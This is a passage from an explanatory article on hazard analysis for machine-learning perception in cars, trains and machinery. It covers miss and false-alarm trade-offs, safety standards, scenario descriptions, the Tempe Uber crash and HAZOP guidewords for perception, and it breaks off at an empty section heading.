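# Hazard analysis and test data selection for machine-learning perception in safety-critical systems

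## What do perception components do, and what makes their errors hazardous?

A perception component turns a system's sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In a car, it reports lane markings, other vehicles and people on the road. On a driverless train, it looks for obstacles on the track. On an industrial machine, it may be a vision system that detects humans, an example from EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Engineers increasingly train these components instead of programming them by hand. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels that people attached to example images. Engineers use training because conventional automation cannot perceive surroundings and obstacles reliably enough for the job, according to the German standards institute DIN's final report on a driverless-train project.

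Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could hurt someone, ideally before it enters service. Test data selection means choosing the recordings on which engineers measure how often a perception component makes errors. The two belong together because an error rate means little until engineers know which errors can injure people.

### From sensor reading to braking

In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera delivers perhaps 20 images a second. A neural network marks regions of each image and gives each region a class and a score, such as 93% for "pedestrian". Other software discards regions with low scores, tracks the remaining objects from image to image and combines them with radar or lidar (laser ranging) data. The result is a "world model", a running record of what is around the car, where it is and how it is moving. Planning software then checks whether the car's path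 will cross a pedestrian's path and, if so, commands the brakes.

Molloy and McDermid (2022) point out in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that the planning software has to treat the world model as true because it has nothing else to check it against. A vehicle can therefore hit a person who is missing from the world model, even if its braking software works perfectly.

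The world model also always lags slightly behind the world, and this lag can be hazardous. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to process the images and build up brake pressure, then slows at 8 metres per second squared, stops in about 19 metres. If the first usable report of a person ahead comes when they are 15 metres away, the car still hits them at almost 30 km/h.

### Misses and false alarms

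A target is an object or event that the component must detect, here a person or obstacle in the car's path. Background is everything else in the sensor data, such as road surface, shadows and lamp posts, and should not trigger a detection. A miss (or false negative) is a target that the component fails to report. A false alarm (or false positive) is a report of a target that is not there.

Whether either error matters depends on what the rest of the car is doing. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons" (quoted in Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*). A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car closing on a person it has not detected, or braking hard when the motorway ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind. A miss in a parked car creates no hazard. Risk combines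 the likelihood of harm with its severity, and car makers usually add controllability, which is how easily the driver or someone else could still avert the harm.

False alarms from a perception component can injure people, just as missed detections can. Carrier Management (2022) quotes a complaint from a Honda owner who said their car came to a complete stop on an interstate and was hit from behind, injuring two people. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to unprompted braking in Honda CR-V and Accord cars. Its file on Daimler trucks, where drivers reported the same behaviour, contains 347 reports, including 24 crashes or fires and 13 injury incidents. Most of these data come from owners' complaints, and neither file establishes that a learned component was to blame. But a false alarm can trigger unnecessary braking and cause a rear-end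 collision whether or not the detector uses machine learning.

Engineers can trade one error for the other. If the software accepts pedestrian scores above 50% instead of 90%, it will miss fewer people but brake for shadows more often. In practice, no threshold removes both errors, because the scores don't perfectly separate pedestrians from the background.

A perception component can also detect an object but misclassify it. Planning software predicts an object's movement partly from its class, so a wrong class can lead to a wrong prediction of where the object will be a second later. Molloy and McDermid note that such misclassification was one of the factors in the official investigation of the fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona.

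### Why a learned component resists classical safety analysis

Classical safety engineering starts from a specification of what each part must do. Engineers check each design step against the one before and trace every requirement back to a hazard. Salay and colleagues observe that ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification exists.

Nobody can write a complete rule for identifying a pedestrian. A rule that requires two legs and an upright posture excludes a person in a wheelchair, a child crouching after a ball and anyone half hidden by a van, and each correction leads to another exception. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that people understand such categories partly through examples, and they conclude that perception may require machine learning. Partial rules are still possible, such as their example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. This rule lets software reject some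 false alarms but doesn't help it find a person the network has missed.

The training examples take the place of the missing specification. Nobody can collect every possible image, so the specification stays incomplete, and safety depends on the assumption that the network will behave sensibly on inputs that lie between the examples (National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2025). This is a strong assumption for some learning algorithms, because slight changes to an input can change the output considerably (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, *What's Really Different with AI?*, 2025).

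Reading the network does not help much either. An engineer can go through a hand-written program line by line to find out why it brakes, but a network's behaviour is determined by numbers (trillions, in the largest models) that no human can follow. It may therefore work for the wrong reasons without anyone noticing. The National Academies report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on background snow as evidence for bears, so it would have passed any test in which the bears stood in snow.

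Perception components sometimes also make mistakes while working exactly as built, whereas safety engineers are used to asking how often a part fails and what happens when it does. Distant objects, fog and darkness make images ambiguous. Training data have gaps and wrong labels, and learning algorithms tend to gain accuracy on common cases by making more mistakes on rare ones.

Nolte and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the open world in which automated vehicles operate, and less of it to machine learning than people often suppose. Developers cannot foresee every situation on a public road, whatever technique they use. That seems right, and a programmer would find "pedestrian" just as hard to specify. Machine learning adds questions about the data (which examples, with which labels, covering which conditions) and about the opacity of the trained model. It does not add a new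 kind of failure at the output. Salay and colleagues point out that a faulty network fails as faulty software usually does, by giving an incorrect output for some input. Engineers can therefore still analyse the consequences of a miss or a false alarm in the usual way, but they have much more trouble predicting which inputs will produce one.

### Faults and limits of the intended function

A fault is a defect in a part, such as a loose camera cable, a corrupted memory cell, or a programming mistake. A limit of the intended function occurs when every part works as its makers intended, but the design or specification is not good enough for the situation. For example, a low sun can leave the camera too little contrast to show a person in dark clothes. Here, "malfunction" means any response that differs from the one the situation required, so it covers both cases.

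A workshop can find and replace a faulty part, but it has nothing to replace when the error comes from a limit of the design. In the Honda investigation, NHTSA reported that dealers often could not reproduce the braking, or told owners that it was normal operation.

Limits only make sense relative to the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, such as places, speeds, weather and light. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). For example, a system's ODD might be motorways in daytime and good weather. Rail has begun to use the same idea, and VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025) announced a German specification for describing the ODD of AI systems on trains.

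A system should not operate outside its ODD, but it often relies on a perception component to detect whether it is inside, too. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hands-off driving feature that may operate only on divided highways with clear lane markings. The perception component incorrectly detects these conditions, the feature switches on, and the driver lets go of the wheel on a road where the driver needs to steer.

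Abbaspour and colleagues rated this event QM ("quality management") under ISO 26262, below the lowest of the standard's four safety levels, because the driver stays responsible for the car. They also analyzed it under ISO 21448, the standard for limits of the intended function, and found that it could cause severe injuries and that the remaining risk needed a closer look. They assumed, but did not measure, that this risk exceeds the accepted limit. The example still shows that a component can get the lowest rating in a fault-based procedure and be able to hurt someone while working as built.

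### From a risk limit to a performance target

If errors are certain to occur, a component needs a performance target, which is a numerical limit on its errors derived from the risk accepted for the whole system. Under ISO 21448, engineers start with an acceptance criterion, such as requiring the automated function to pose no more risk than a competent human driver. They then break it down into measurable targets for different classes of scenario.

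A simple version of the arithmetic for misses needs four quantities. *R* is the accepted rate of injuries from misses, per hour of driving. *e* is the number of times per hour that a person is in the car's path. *p* is the probability that the component misses that person for too long to stop, and *h* is the probability that such a miss ends in injury. The injury rate is *e* × *p* × *h*, so the component must satisfy

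*p* ≤ *R* / (*e* × *h*).

In an example with invented numbers, the accepted rate is one injury in 10 million hours, a person is in the path once every 1,000 hours, and half of all misses cause an injury. The miss probability *p* can then be at most 0.0002, or one miss in 5,000 encounters.

False alarms need their own limit. Molloy and McDermid start with a failure of the whole car, braking without cause, and derive from it a requirement on how often perception may report an object that is not there. If society also accepts one injury in 10 million hours from this source, and one needless emergency stop in 200 injures somebody, the car may make one such stop in 50,000 hours. At 20 images a second, that is one stop in 3.6 billion images. Because the permitted rate is so low, a single image should not be enough to trigger the brakes, and a detector's accuracy per image, which developers quote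 most often, is weak evidence of safety by itself.

The factor *h* depends on the rest of the design. An attentive driver, a lower speed or a second sensor reduces it, so the component may err more often for the same risk. The National Academies report therefore treats the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate and the cost of catching errors elsewhere. It adds that error rates should be much smaller in scenarios where the harm would be more severe. For the highest safety levels, Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data could suffice, and they recommend redundancy, such as several recognisers with different models and training sets. In the example above, two recognisers that each missed one person in 71 would together meet the limit of one in 5,000, provided that the car brakes when either reports a person and that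 their misses are independent. Independence is a strong condition, because fog can make both miss the same person. A car that brakes for either recogniser also brakes for the false alarms of both.

Both *e* and *h* are hard to estimate for a system that has not yet driven, and any error in them carries over into the target. Nolte and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, say that research connecting a model's performance figures to the safety of the whole system is still urgently needed.

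### The standards

Four documents for road vehicles recur throughout this field. According to ISO, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), excludes those malfunctions and covers insufficiencies of specification or performance, including the chain of causes by which they lead to harm. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI systems and adds requirements on datasets, but leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level. UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

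Other industries were further behind in late 2026. In aviation, EUROCAE's *WG-114* was developing the machine-learning standard ED-324 with the engineering society SAE, and still listed it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The Air Current reports that the first version will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. The European regulator, EASA, proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and further guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026).

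For rail software, a draft amendment to the standard EN 50716 would add guidance on machine learning without changing the requirements. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026) says the requirements would stay the same because AI standards for safety-critical uses are still at an early stage. The amendment's planned AI examples come from areas that are not safety-critical, so a team building an obstacle detector for a train will find little help in it.

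ISO is developing a machinery standard more closely related to ISO 21448, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, which had reached the committee-draft stage. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP reports that the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the requirements for high-risk AI to the regulation, and that no harmonised standards on AI exist under it yet.

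## How is a hazardous scenario described?

Engineers cannot set a performance target, which limits how often a component may err, until they have written down which errors matter and in what circumstances. They do this by describing hazardous scenarios, which are situations that can lead to harm. Each description has three parts.

The external stimulus is any object, event or condition in the world that reaches the sensors, including weather and lighting. The internal response is what the perception component reports about the stimulus and what the rest of the system does with that report. The malfunction is a response that differs from the one the situation required. Suppose a tree has fallen across the track in front of a driverless train in heavy rain (the stimulus). The obstacle detector reports a clear track and the train keeps its speed (the response). The detector should have reported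 the tree early enough for the train to stop, so the malfunction is a miss.

These terms are plain descriptions, not taken from a standard. Published schemes, most of them written for road vehicles, divide the same events into categories with other names.

### What each part contributes

Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2016) point out in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* that malfunctioning behaviour cannot cause harm without a scene around the vehicle. The details of the scene also change the risk. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with the help of language models, includes a case in which a car at 40 km/h follows another at 20 km/h. In the experts' description, the car accelerates unexpectedly on a downhill road and hits the vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's description had the right malfunction and collision but left out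 the slope and the distance. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared (an invented figure), it closes a gap of 33 metres in 3.6 seconds and a gap of 10 metres in 1.4 seconds. A driver might well intervene in the longer time but probably not in the shorter one, so the distance affects the controllability rating.

Engineers need to know the system's internal response because different errors can produce the same behaviour. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian may have failed to detect the person, located them in the wrong lane, or predicted that they would stay on the kerb. More training images of pedestrians might fix the missed detection but not the wrong prediction.

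An analysis can also trace the internal path in detail and leave out much of the environment. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes, to connect a failed alert in an emergency braking system to the learned component that detects a sign. To keep the illustration simple, it assumes that the scene contains nothing the component could mistake for that sign. The fault tree therefore cannot show what happens when a look-alike sign, which is an external stimulus, appears.

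Whether behaviour counts as a malfunction depends on the standard of correctness, and this field uses more than one. ISO 26262, as quoted by Bagschik and colleagues, defines malfunctioning behaviour as failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". This definition is narrower than the one used here. Under it, a detector that performs exactly as designed does not malfunction, even if it misses a person. To cover such cases, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" in the definition of a hazard. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level", whether or not anything has failed.

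### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 gives its own account of how a limit of the intended function leads to an injury. ISO illustrates part of it with a car whose automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The sequence below adds a lorry behind the car to that example.

1. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the example it is whatever circumstance makes the sign look like a vehicle. Several conditions can also build up gradually.
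2. The condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness already present in the system. This can be an insufficiency of specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included in the requirements, or a performance insufficiency, such as a sensor's short range. Here it is the classifier's low accuracy.
3. The weakness produces an output insufficiency, the wrong output of one element: "vehicle ahead".
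4. That output, alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, in this case needless braking.
5. The hazardous behaviour creates a hazard. Harm follows if the scenario contains conditions in which the hazard can injure someone, such as the lorry close behind, and nobody gains control in time.

The sign causes the error, and the lorry makes it dangerous. An analyst who uses the three-part description has to record both, even though the lorry may never appear in the forward camera's image.

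Human behaviour can also trigger a system's error or make the error harder to control. ISO treats switching on a motorway function in town as a potential triggering condition, because this direct misuse can lead the car to miss a stop sign. ISO classes falling asleep while supervising a hands-free system as indirect misuse, because it makes an error harder to control but does not cause it. Harm may require several conditions at once. In another ISO example, a car with a driver-monitoring camera follows a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and some further condition prevents the camera from detecting the inattention.

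The sequence can stop at any step. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, describe a network that encounters an unfamiliar type of stop sign. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for another one that also requires stopping, the car still stops despite the wrong output. They also warn against working on wrong outputs directly, because very different triggering conditions can produce the same wrong output and need different remedies. A network may miss a stop sign because someone has stuck a misleading patch near it, or because the training data contained no signs of that design. Adding training examples of the design would not protect the network against the patch.

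Some triggering conditions are ones that no detector could report. Nolte and colleagues analyse one such condition, the presence of a pedestrian in an occluded area, hidden from the car. The weakness is that the specification contains no occluded areas from which people might emerge, so the car cannot predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. Collecting more pictures of pedestrians does not help. Nolte and colleagues propose that the world model should represent occluded areas and that developers should specify how the car must behave near them.

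Older literature uses other terms for the external part. The 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448 used "triggering events", and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) lists "external influencing factor" and "criticality phenomenon" as similar terms.

### Errors in the world model

Molloy and McDermid focus on the middle of this sequence. They use the term "hazardous internal system state" for cases where the system's model of its environment, or of itself, differs significantly from reality. A car is in such a state if its model of itself shows working brakes when the brakes do not work, or if its world model is missing a pedestrian.

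The definition includes "significantly" because every world model is somewhat out of date and approximate, and sensors become less precise with distance. An error of half a metre in a person's position hardly matters at 80 metres, but at a few metres it can determine whether the car treats the person as standing on the kerb or in its lane. The definition is useful because it directs attention to the world model that the planning software uses, but the analyst still has to work out how large a difference is significant in each situation.

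In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) represent a perception task as a function *T* that gives the correct output *T*(*x*) for each sensor input *x*. A misperception is any frame in which the component's output differs from *T*(*x*). For a camera, a frame is a single image and the component's output for it. Many misperceptions are harmless, such as failing to report a distant car, so the paper defines patterns of misperception. One pattern might contain every frame in which the component misses an object within 20 metres, and another every drive in which this happens in at least 30% of the frames.

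A hazardous misperception pattern consists of a driving situation and the sequences of misperceptions that make it dangerous. For example, a car waiting to turn left at an intersection (in right-hand traffic) will collide with an oncoming car if it turns when that car is too close to stop. The driving situation includes the oncoming car and its inability to stop. The misperception sequences are those in which the perception component, over several frames, fails to detect the oncoming car or misjudges its position or speed, so that the software treats the road as clear. A drive matches the pattern only if it contains both the situation and one of these sequences.

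The order of the errors matters as well as their number. At 20 images a second, a component that misses the oncoming car in 30% of the images over two seconds misses it 12 times. If the misses are scattered, tracking software can usually bridge each gap of about a twentieth of a second. But 12 misses in a row leave the car undetected for 0.6 seconds, during which it travels 8 metres at 50 km/h, and the planner may start the turn. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on object detection with lidar, likewise applies its results only to the detector and not to whole scenarios, because tracking, sensor fusion and motion planning lie between the detector and any hazardous behaviour.

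Salay and colleagues use the pairs to break a limit on crashes into limits that engineers can estimate separately: how often the driving situation arises, how often the misperception pattern occurs, and how often a crash results. These correspond roughly to *e*, *p* and *h* in the earlier arithmetic for misses. The patterns are defined for the task rather than for a particular network, so a team can replace its detector and check the new one against the same patterns.

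To use the method, a team has to determine, by analysis and experiment, which sequences would cause the dangerous turn, and provide evidence that it has found all of them. The method also assumes that every other part of the car works as designed. A new planner that waits longer before turning would tolerate longer gaps in detection, so the team would have to work out the sequences again.

### When accurate output is hazardous

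Salay and colleagues' pattern starts from a wrong output. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) argue that a correct output can also contribute to a hazard. They sort hazardous outputs into four hazard contribution modes, based on whether the output is accurate or contains an error large enough to matter, and whether the developers expected such performance given the requirements and what they observed in validation.

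In the expected and accurate mode, a lane-keeping component correctly measures the distance to lane markings, but they are old markings that are still visible after road workers removed or replaced them. The car follows them into the neighbouring lane. The component would get a perfect score on a test that checked only the measured position of painted lines. This is still a malfunction in the broader sense, because the situation required the position of the lane now in use.

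The "expected with error" mode covers the more familiar case, in which the road is marked normally but small errors from the sensor, its mounting and later processing add up until the component places the lane boundary farther away than it is. The car then leaves its lane because of a correction meant to keep it there.

Their example of the unexpected and accurate mode comes from aviation and concerns a component that chooses manoeuvres. An unmanned aircraft was trained by reinforcement learning to avoid collisions, and banking left is often a good choice. When another aircraft appears head-on at short range, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the unmanned aircraft banks left, the two turn into each other's path. The remaining mode, unexpected with error, combines an inaccurate output with conditions or effects that the developers did not anticipate.

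Smith and colleagues distinguish these modes from failure modes, which are the ways a part can fail. Some failures never contribute to a hazard, and an output can be hazardous even when nothing has failed. They recommend using the modes alongside conventional failure analysis. They think hazards in the expected modes can mostly be prevented during development, while those in the unexpected modes need to be detected and recovered from during operation.

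The distinction between expected and unexpected is less clear than the one between accurate and inaccurate. The lane-marking example arises because developers did not consider removed markings in the training data, which seems like a failure to anticipate them. Smith and colleagues see little conceptual difference between the expected and unexpected modes and think their causes overlap. The lasting contribution is the separation of accuracy from safety.

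The schemes fit the three-part description as follows.

| Scheme | External stimulus | Internal response | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO (ISO 21448) | Triggering condition | Output of an element and the system's reaction | Output insufficiency; at vehicle level, hazardous behaviour |
| Molloy and McDermid | The real surroundings | World model | Significant difference between the two |
| Salay and colleagues | Driving situation, including other people's reactions | Output for each frame | Sequence of misperceptions |
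| Smith and colleagues | Inputs, anticipated or not | Accurate or inaccurate output | Output beyond a safety threshold |
| Bagschik and colleagues | Scene | Operating mode and function | Malfunction of that function |

The functional insufficiency of ISO 21448 has no separate column because it is the reason for the malfunction, and a three-part description can be complete before anyone knows that reason.

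### The Tempe crash in three parts

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

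The external stimulus was a person pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The internal response changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
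| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car's radar detected her when she was still about 108 metres away, calculated from the speeds and distances NTSB gives. Braking gently from that point, at about 2 metres per second squared, would have stopped the car in time. The component would have passed a test that checked only whether it reported an object.

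The software first failed in predicting her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it assumed she would travel along the traffic lane she was in. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

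The braking response then malfunctioned. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Even with no delay, stopping in the remaining distance would have required braking at just over 8 metres per second squared, and the developers had limited automatic braking to 7. They had also programmed the car to delay its emergency response by one second, because they worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. In such cases the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, without hard braking to reduce the force of the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit her.

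The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Much of this behaviour was therefore not a malfunction when measured against design intent. In the terms of ISO 21448, published four years later, the triggering condition was a person crossing with a bicycle away from a crosswalk, which activated insufficiencies in the specification.

A technical description like this does not establish who was responsible. NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had designed the car to rely on the operator in emergencies, but the car did not alert her when its one-second pause began.

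Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when braking can't prevent a collision. The first change repairs the prediction and the second repairs the braking. The description "the car failed to brake for a pedestrian" would not have shown that either repair was needed.

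### Malfunctions multiplied by scenes

The Tempe scenario was identified after the crash, but engineers have to find such scenarios before a system enters service. The obvious systematic method is to pair every malfunction with every scene, which gives |*M*| × |*S*| combinations to consider for |*M*| malfunctions and |*S*| scenes.

Bagschik and colleagues did this for a vehicle with a very limited job. It drives without a human on the hard shoulder of a motorway, behind a lead vehicle, to shield road workers from traffic, and in its automated modes it goes no faster than 10 km/h. They listed 16 functions and derived 37 malfunctions from them with the help of keywords such as "no" and "too large". They crossed these with four operating modes and a coarse set of scenes, in which the weather, for example, was simply inside or outside the permitted range. The result was 21,312 events. (This total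 corresponds to 144 scenes, though the paper gives 145.)

A database then removed events that made no sense, such as failing to recognise an object where there was none, and events that involved more than one malfunction or breach of the operating limits. That left 1,462 events, of which experts judged 750 hazardous. In one of them, the vehicle follows the leading vehicle at 10 km/h and disregards a person or animal on the hard shoulder.

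Considering only single malfunctions keeps the list short, and Bagschik and colleagues expect it to grow significantly without this restriction. The 37 malfunctions form 666 pairs, which is 18 times as many cases before any filtering. More detailed scenes would also lengthen the list. A team could make a system look safer just by describing its scenes in more detail, because a more detailed scene occurs less often, which lowers its exposure rating and can lower the required safety level.

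Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, shorten the list by describing how the vehicle's movement, as seen from outside, can deviate from what the scenario requires. The vehicle can fail to accelerate, brake or change course when it should, or do any of these when it should not. This makes the list shorter because many malfunctions produce the same movement. For example, they name nine possible sources of a swerve towards oncoming traffic, including inaccurate lane detection, bad trajectory planning and a defective wheel.

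These six deviations cover all 37 malfunctions in the hard-shoulder project. Combined with the same scenes and modes, they would give 3,456 events instead of 21,312 before filtering. Graubohm and colleagues tried the approach on an inner-city scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from a hidden position and waits at the centre line for the car to pass. They identified three hazardous scenarios that endangered the pedestrian and two that endangered the passengers, one of which was sudden hard braking.

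Shortening the list of deviations does not reduce the number of scenes. Graubohm and colleagues acknowledge that, even for a single type of road, systematic generation produces too many scenarios to examine by hand. They recommend starting with a few important scenarios and accept that experts may overlook or misjudge hazards at this stage.

Engineers who start from the vehicle's movement also have to trace each hazard back to the responsible functions, which the longer list of malfunctions already identifies. Test engineers cannot skip this step, because "the car did not slow down for the pedestrian" gives them no basis for choosing images. They need to know whether the perception component would have to miss the pedestrian, misplace them or lose track of them, and for how long.

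## How do engineers work out the ways perception can go wrong?

A perception component can be wrong about a pedestrian in many ways, and engineers who only brainstorm will miss some of them. Structured methods reduce this risk by making a team ask the same questions about every part of a system. One of the most widely used is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed in the early 1970s.

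In a chemical plant, the team goes through the equipment piece by piece, combining parameters such as flow or pressure with guidewords from a fixed list, such as "no", "more" or "less". Each combination suggests a deviation from what the designers intended. Bagschik and colleagues give the example of a valve that lets through too much flow. The team then asks what could cause the deviation, what harm could follow and what would prevent it.

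Engineers can ask the same questions about data flowing between parts of a software system, such as a list of detected objects, as they ask about liquid flowing through pipes. Early versions of HAZOP for software assumed simple data, such as single numbers. Bagschik and colleagues also objected that the HAZOP standard had no guidewords for the tasks of an automated vehicle. Molloy and McDermid set out to provide guidewords for perception.

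### Guidewords for perception

Molloy and McDermid divide an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. They apply the guidewords to the information that passes from understanding to deciding. They started with eleven classical guidewords and dropped "Before" and "After", because they care about what is in the world model and not the order in which it got there. They added "Intermittent" because real perception systems often detect an object, lose it and detect it again.

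The meanings in the table below come from their paper, as do all the examples except those for Less, Early, Late and Intermittent, which are invented.

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No (or Not) | Fails to identify a relevant element of the scene | A detector misses a pedestrian at a crossing |
| More | Identifies more elements than are relevant | An aircraft taxiing system reports joints in the concrete as painted lines |
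| Less | Identifies fewer elements than are relevant | A detector reports two of five track workers |
| As well as | Identifies an element that is not there | A car reports a cloud formation as a crossing truck |
| Part of | Fails to identify an element that is there | A detector misses a pedestrian partly hidden by a tree |
| Other than (or Instead) | Gives an element the wrong class | A car reports the moon as an amber traffic light |
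| Reverse | Changes the sign of a value | A pedestrian walking away appears to be approaching |
| Early | Identifies an object earlier than safety requires, perhaps triggering a needless response | A train brakes for a distant object that will have left the track |
| Late | Identifies an object too late for safe behaviour | A train detects a fallen tree when it can no longer stop |
| Intermittent | Identifies an element in some images only, or keeps changing its class | A cyclist disappears from every third image |

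Several of these guidewords overlap. "No", "Less" and "Part of" all describe misses, and Molloy and McDermid expect that the list may get shorter with experience. The overlap takes some extra time, but a team can note that a guideword adds nothing new and move on.

Many deviations are harmless. A cloud mistaken for a truck will probably disappear from the world model as the car drives on. Mistaking the moon for a traffic light is more dangerous, because the car may slow down when the drivers behind have no reason to expect it.

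### From a deviation to a requirement

Molloy and McDermid demonstrate the method on an automated lane-keeping system, which controls a car's steering and speed within its lane. They assume an earlier analysis has identified the hazards for the whole car, such as leaving the lane, and look for causes in perception. The team first describes a scenario, including the type of road, the system's goal and what counts as success or failure. It then fills in a table with nine columns: function, parameter, guideword, deviation, hazard, situation, consequences, causes and derived safety requirements. A derived safety requirement is something the design must do to make a cause less likely or its consequences less severe.

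The table below shows three entries for lane centring with a camera, with rows and columns swapped to fit the page. Molloy and McDermid leave the requirements out of their tables and discuss a few of them separately, so those in the last row are illustrative.

| Column | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Lane centring | Lane centring | Lane centring |
| Parameter | Lane marking recognition | Lane marking recognition | Predicted lane curvature |
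| Guideword | Other than | Intermittent | Less |
| Deviation | The component reports other markings as lane markings | The component recognises lane markings only some of the time | The component reports the bend ahead as gentler than it is |
| Hazard | The car follows a path outside its lane | The car follows its lane only some of the time | The car does not slow down enough |
| Situation | Urban road | Motorway | Main road with oncoming traffic |
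| Consequences | The car enters a bus lane, cycle lane or pavement, and may hit someone | Erratic driving confuses other drivers and may cause a collision | The car crosses into oncoming traffic or leaves the road |
| Causes | Wrong interpretation of camera data; conditions that hide the markings; conflict with stored data | Faulty camera; wrong interpretation of camera data; conditions that hide the markings | Faulty camera; wrong interpretation of camera data; conflict with stored data |
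| Derived safety requirement | Compare the markings with a map and a second sensor, and alert the driver if they disagree | Use the last reliable lane position for a limited time, then slow down and alert the driver | Keep the error in reported curvature below a set limit |

The team can calculate the limit in the third entry. A car travelling at speed *v* around a bend of radius *r* has a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*, and Molloy and McDermid use a limit of 3 metres per second squared for normal driving. Suppose the planning software chooses a speed that would give 2.5 at the reported radius. If the component reports a radius of 250 metres but the real radius is 150 metres, the car enters the bend at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and its sideways acceleration is almost 4.2, well over the limit.

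Curvature is 1/*r*, so the real acceleration equals 2.5 times the true curvature divided by the reported curvature. It stays within 3 only if the reported curvature is at least 83% of the true value. The component must therefore not understate the curvature by more than about 17%, a limit that test engineers can check.

Other requirements are simple logic checks. Applying "reverse" to the distance to the vehicle in front would place that vehicle behind or inside the car. Molloy and McDermid want software to detect and reject such impossible values. They mention a medical device that killed two people partly because it did not.

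The lane-centring tables cover six parameters and 26 deviations, each on three types of road. None of the 26 uses the guidewords Early or Late, even though detecting a bend too late is as dangerous as underestimating it. The team uses a fixed list of guidewords as prompts but still decides which combinations to pursue.

Engineers can also reason wrongly about a combination they pursue. If a component overstates the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car will brake too late. Molloy and McDermid's table for adaptive cruise control correctly lists the car getting too close as the effect, but their table for emergency braking wrongly lists the car braking too early.

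The causes are also too general to help anyone choose test images, since "wrong interpretation of camera data" could apply to almost any error. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a more detailed list of sensor faults, covering hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, as well as combined faults such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense. A team could fill in the causes column with sensor faults from this list and scene conditions from the CV-HAZOP checklist.

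### HILLS and the causes inside machine learning

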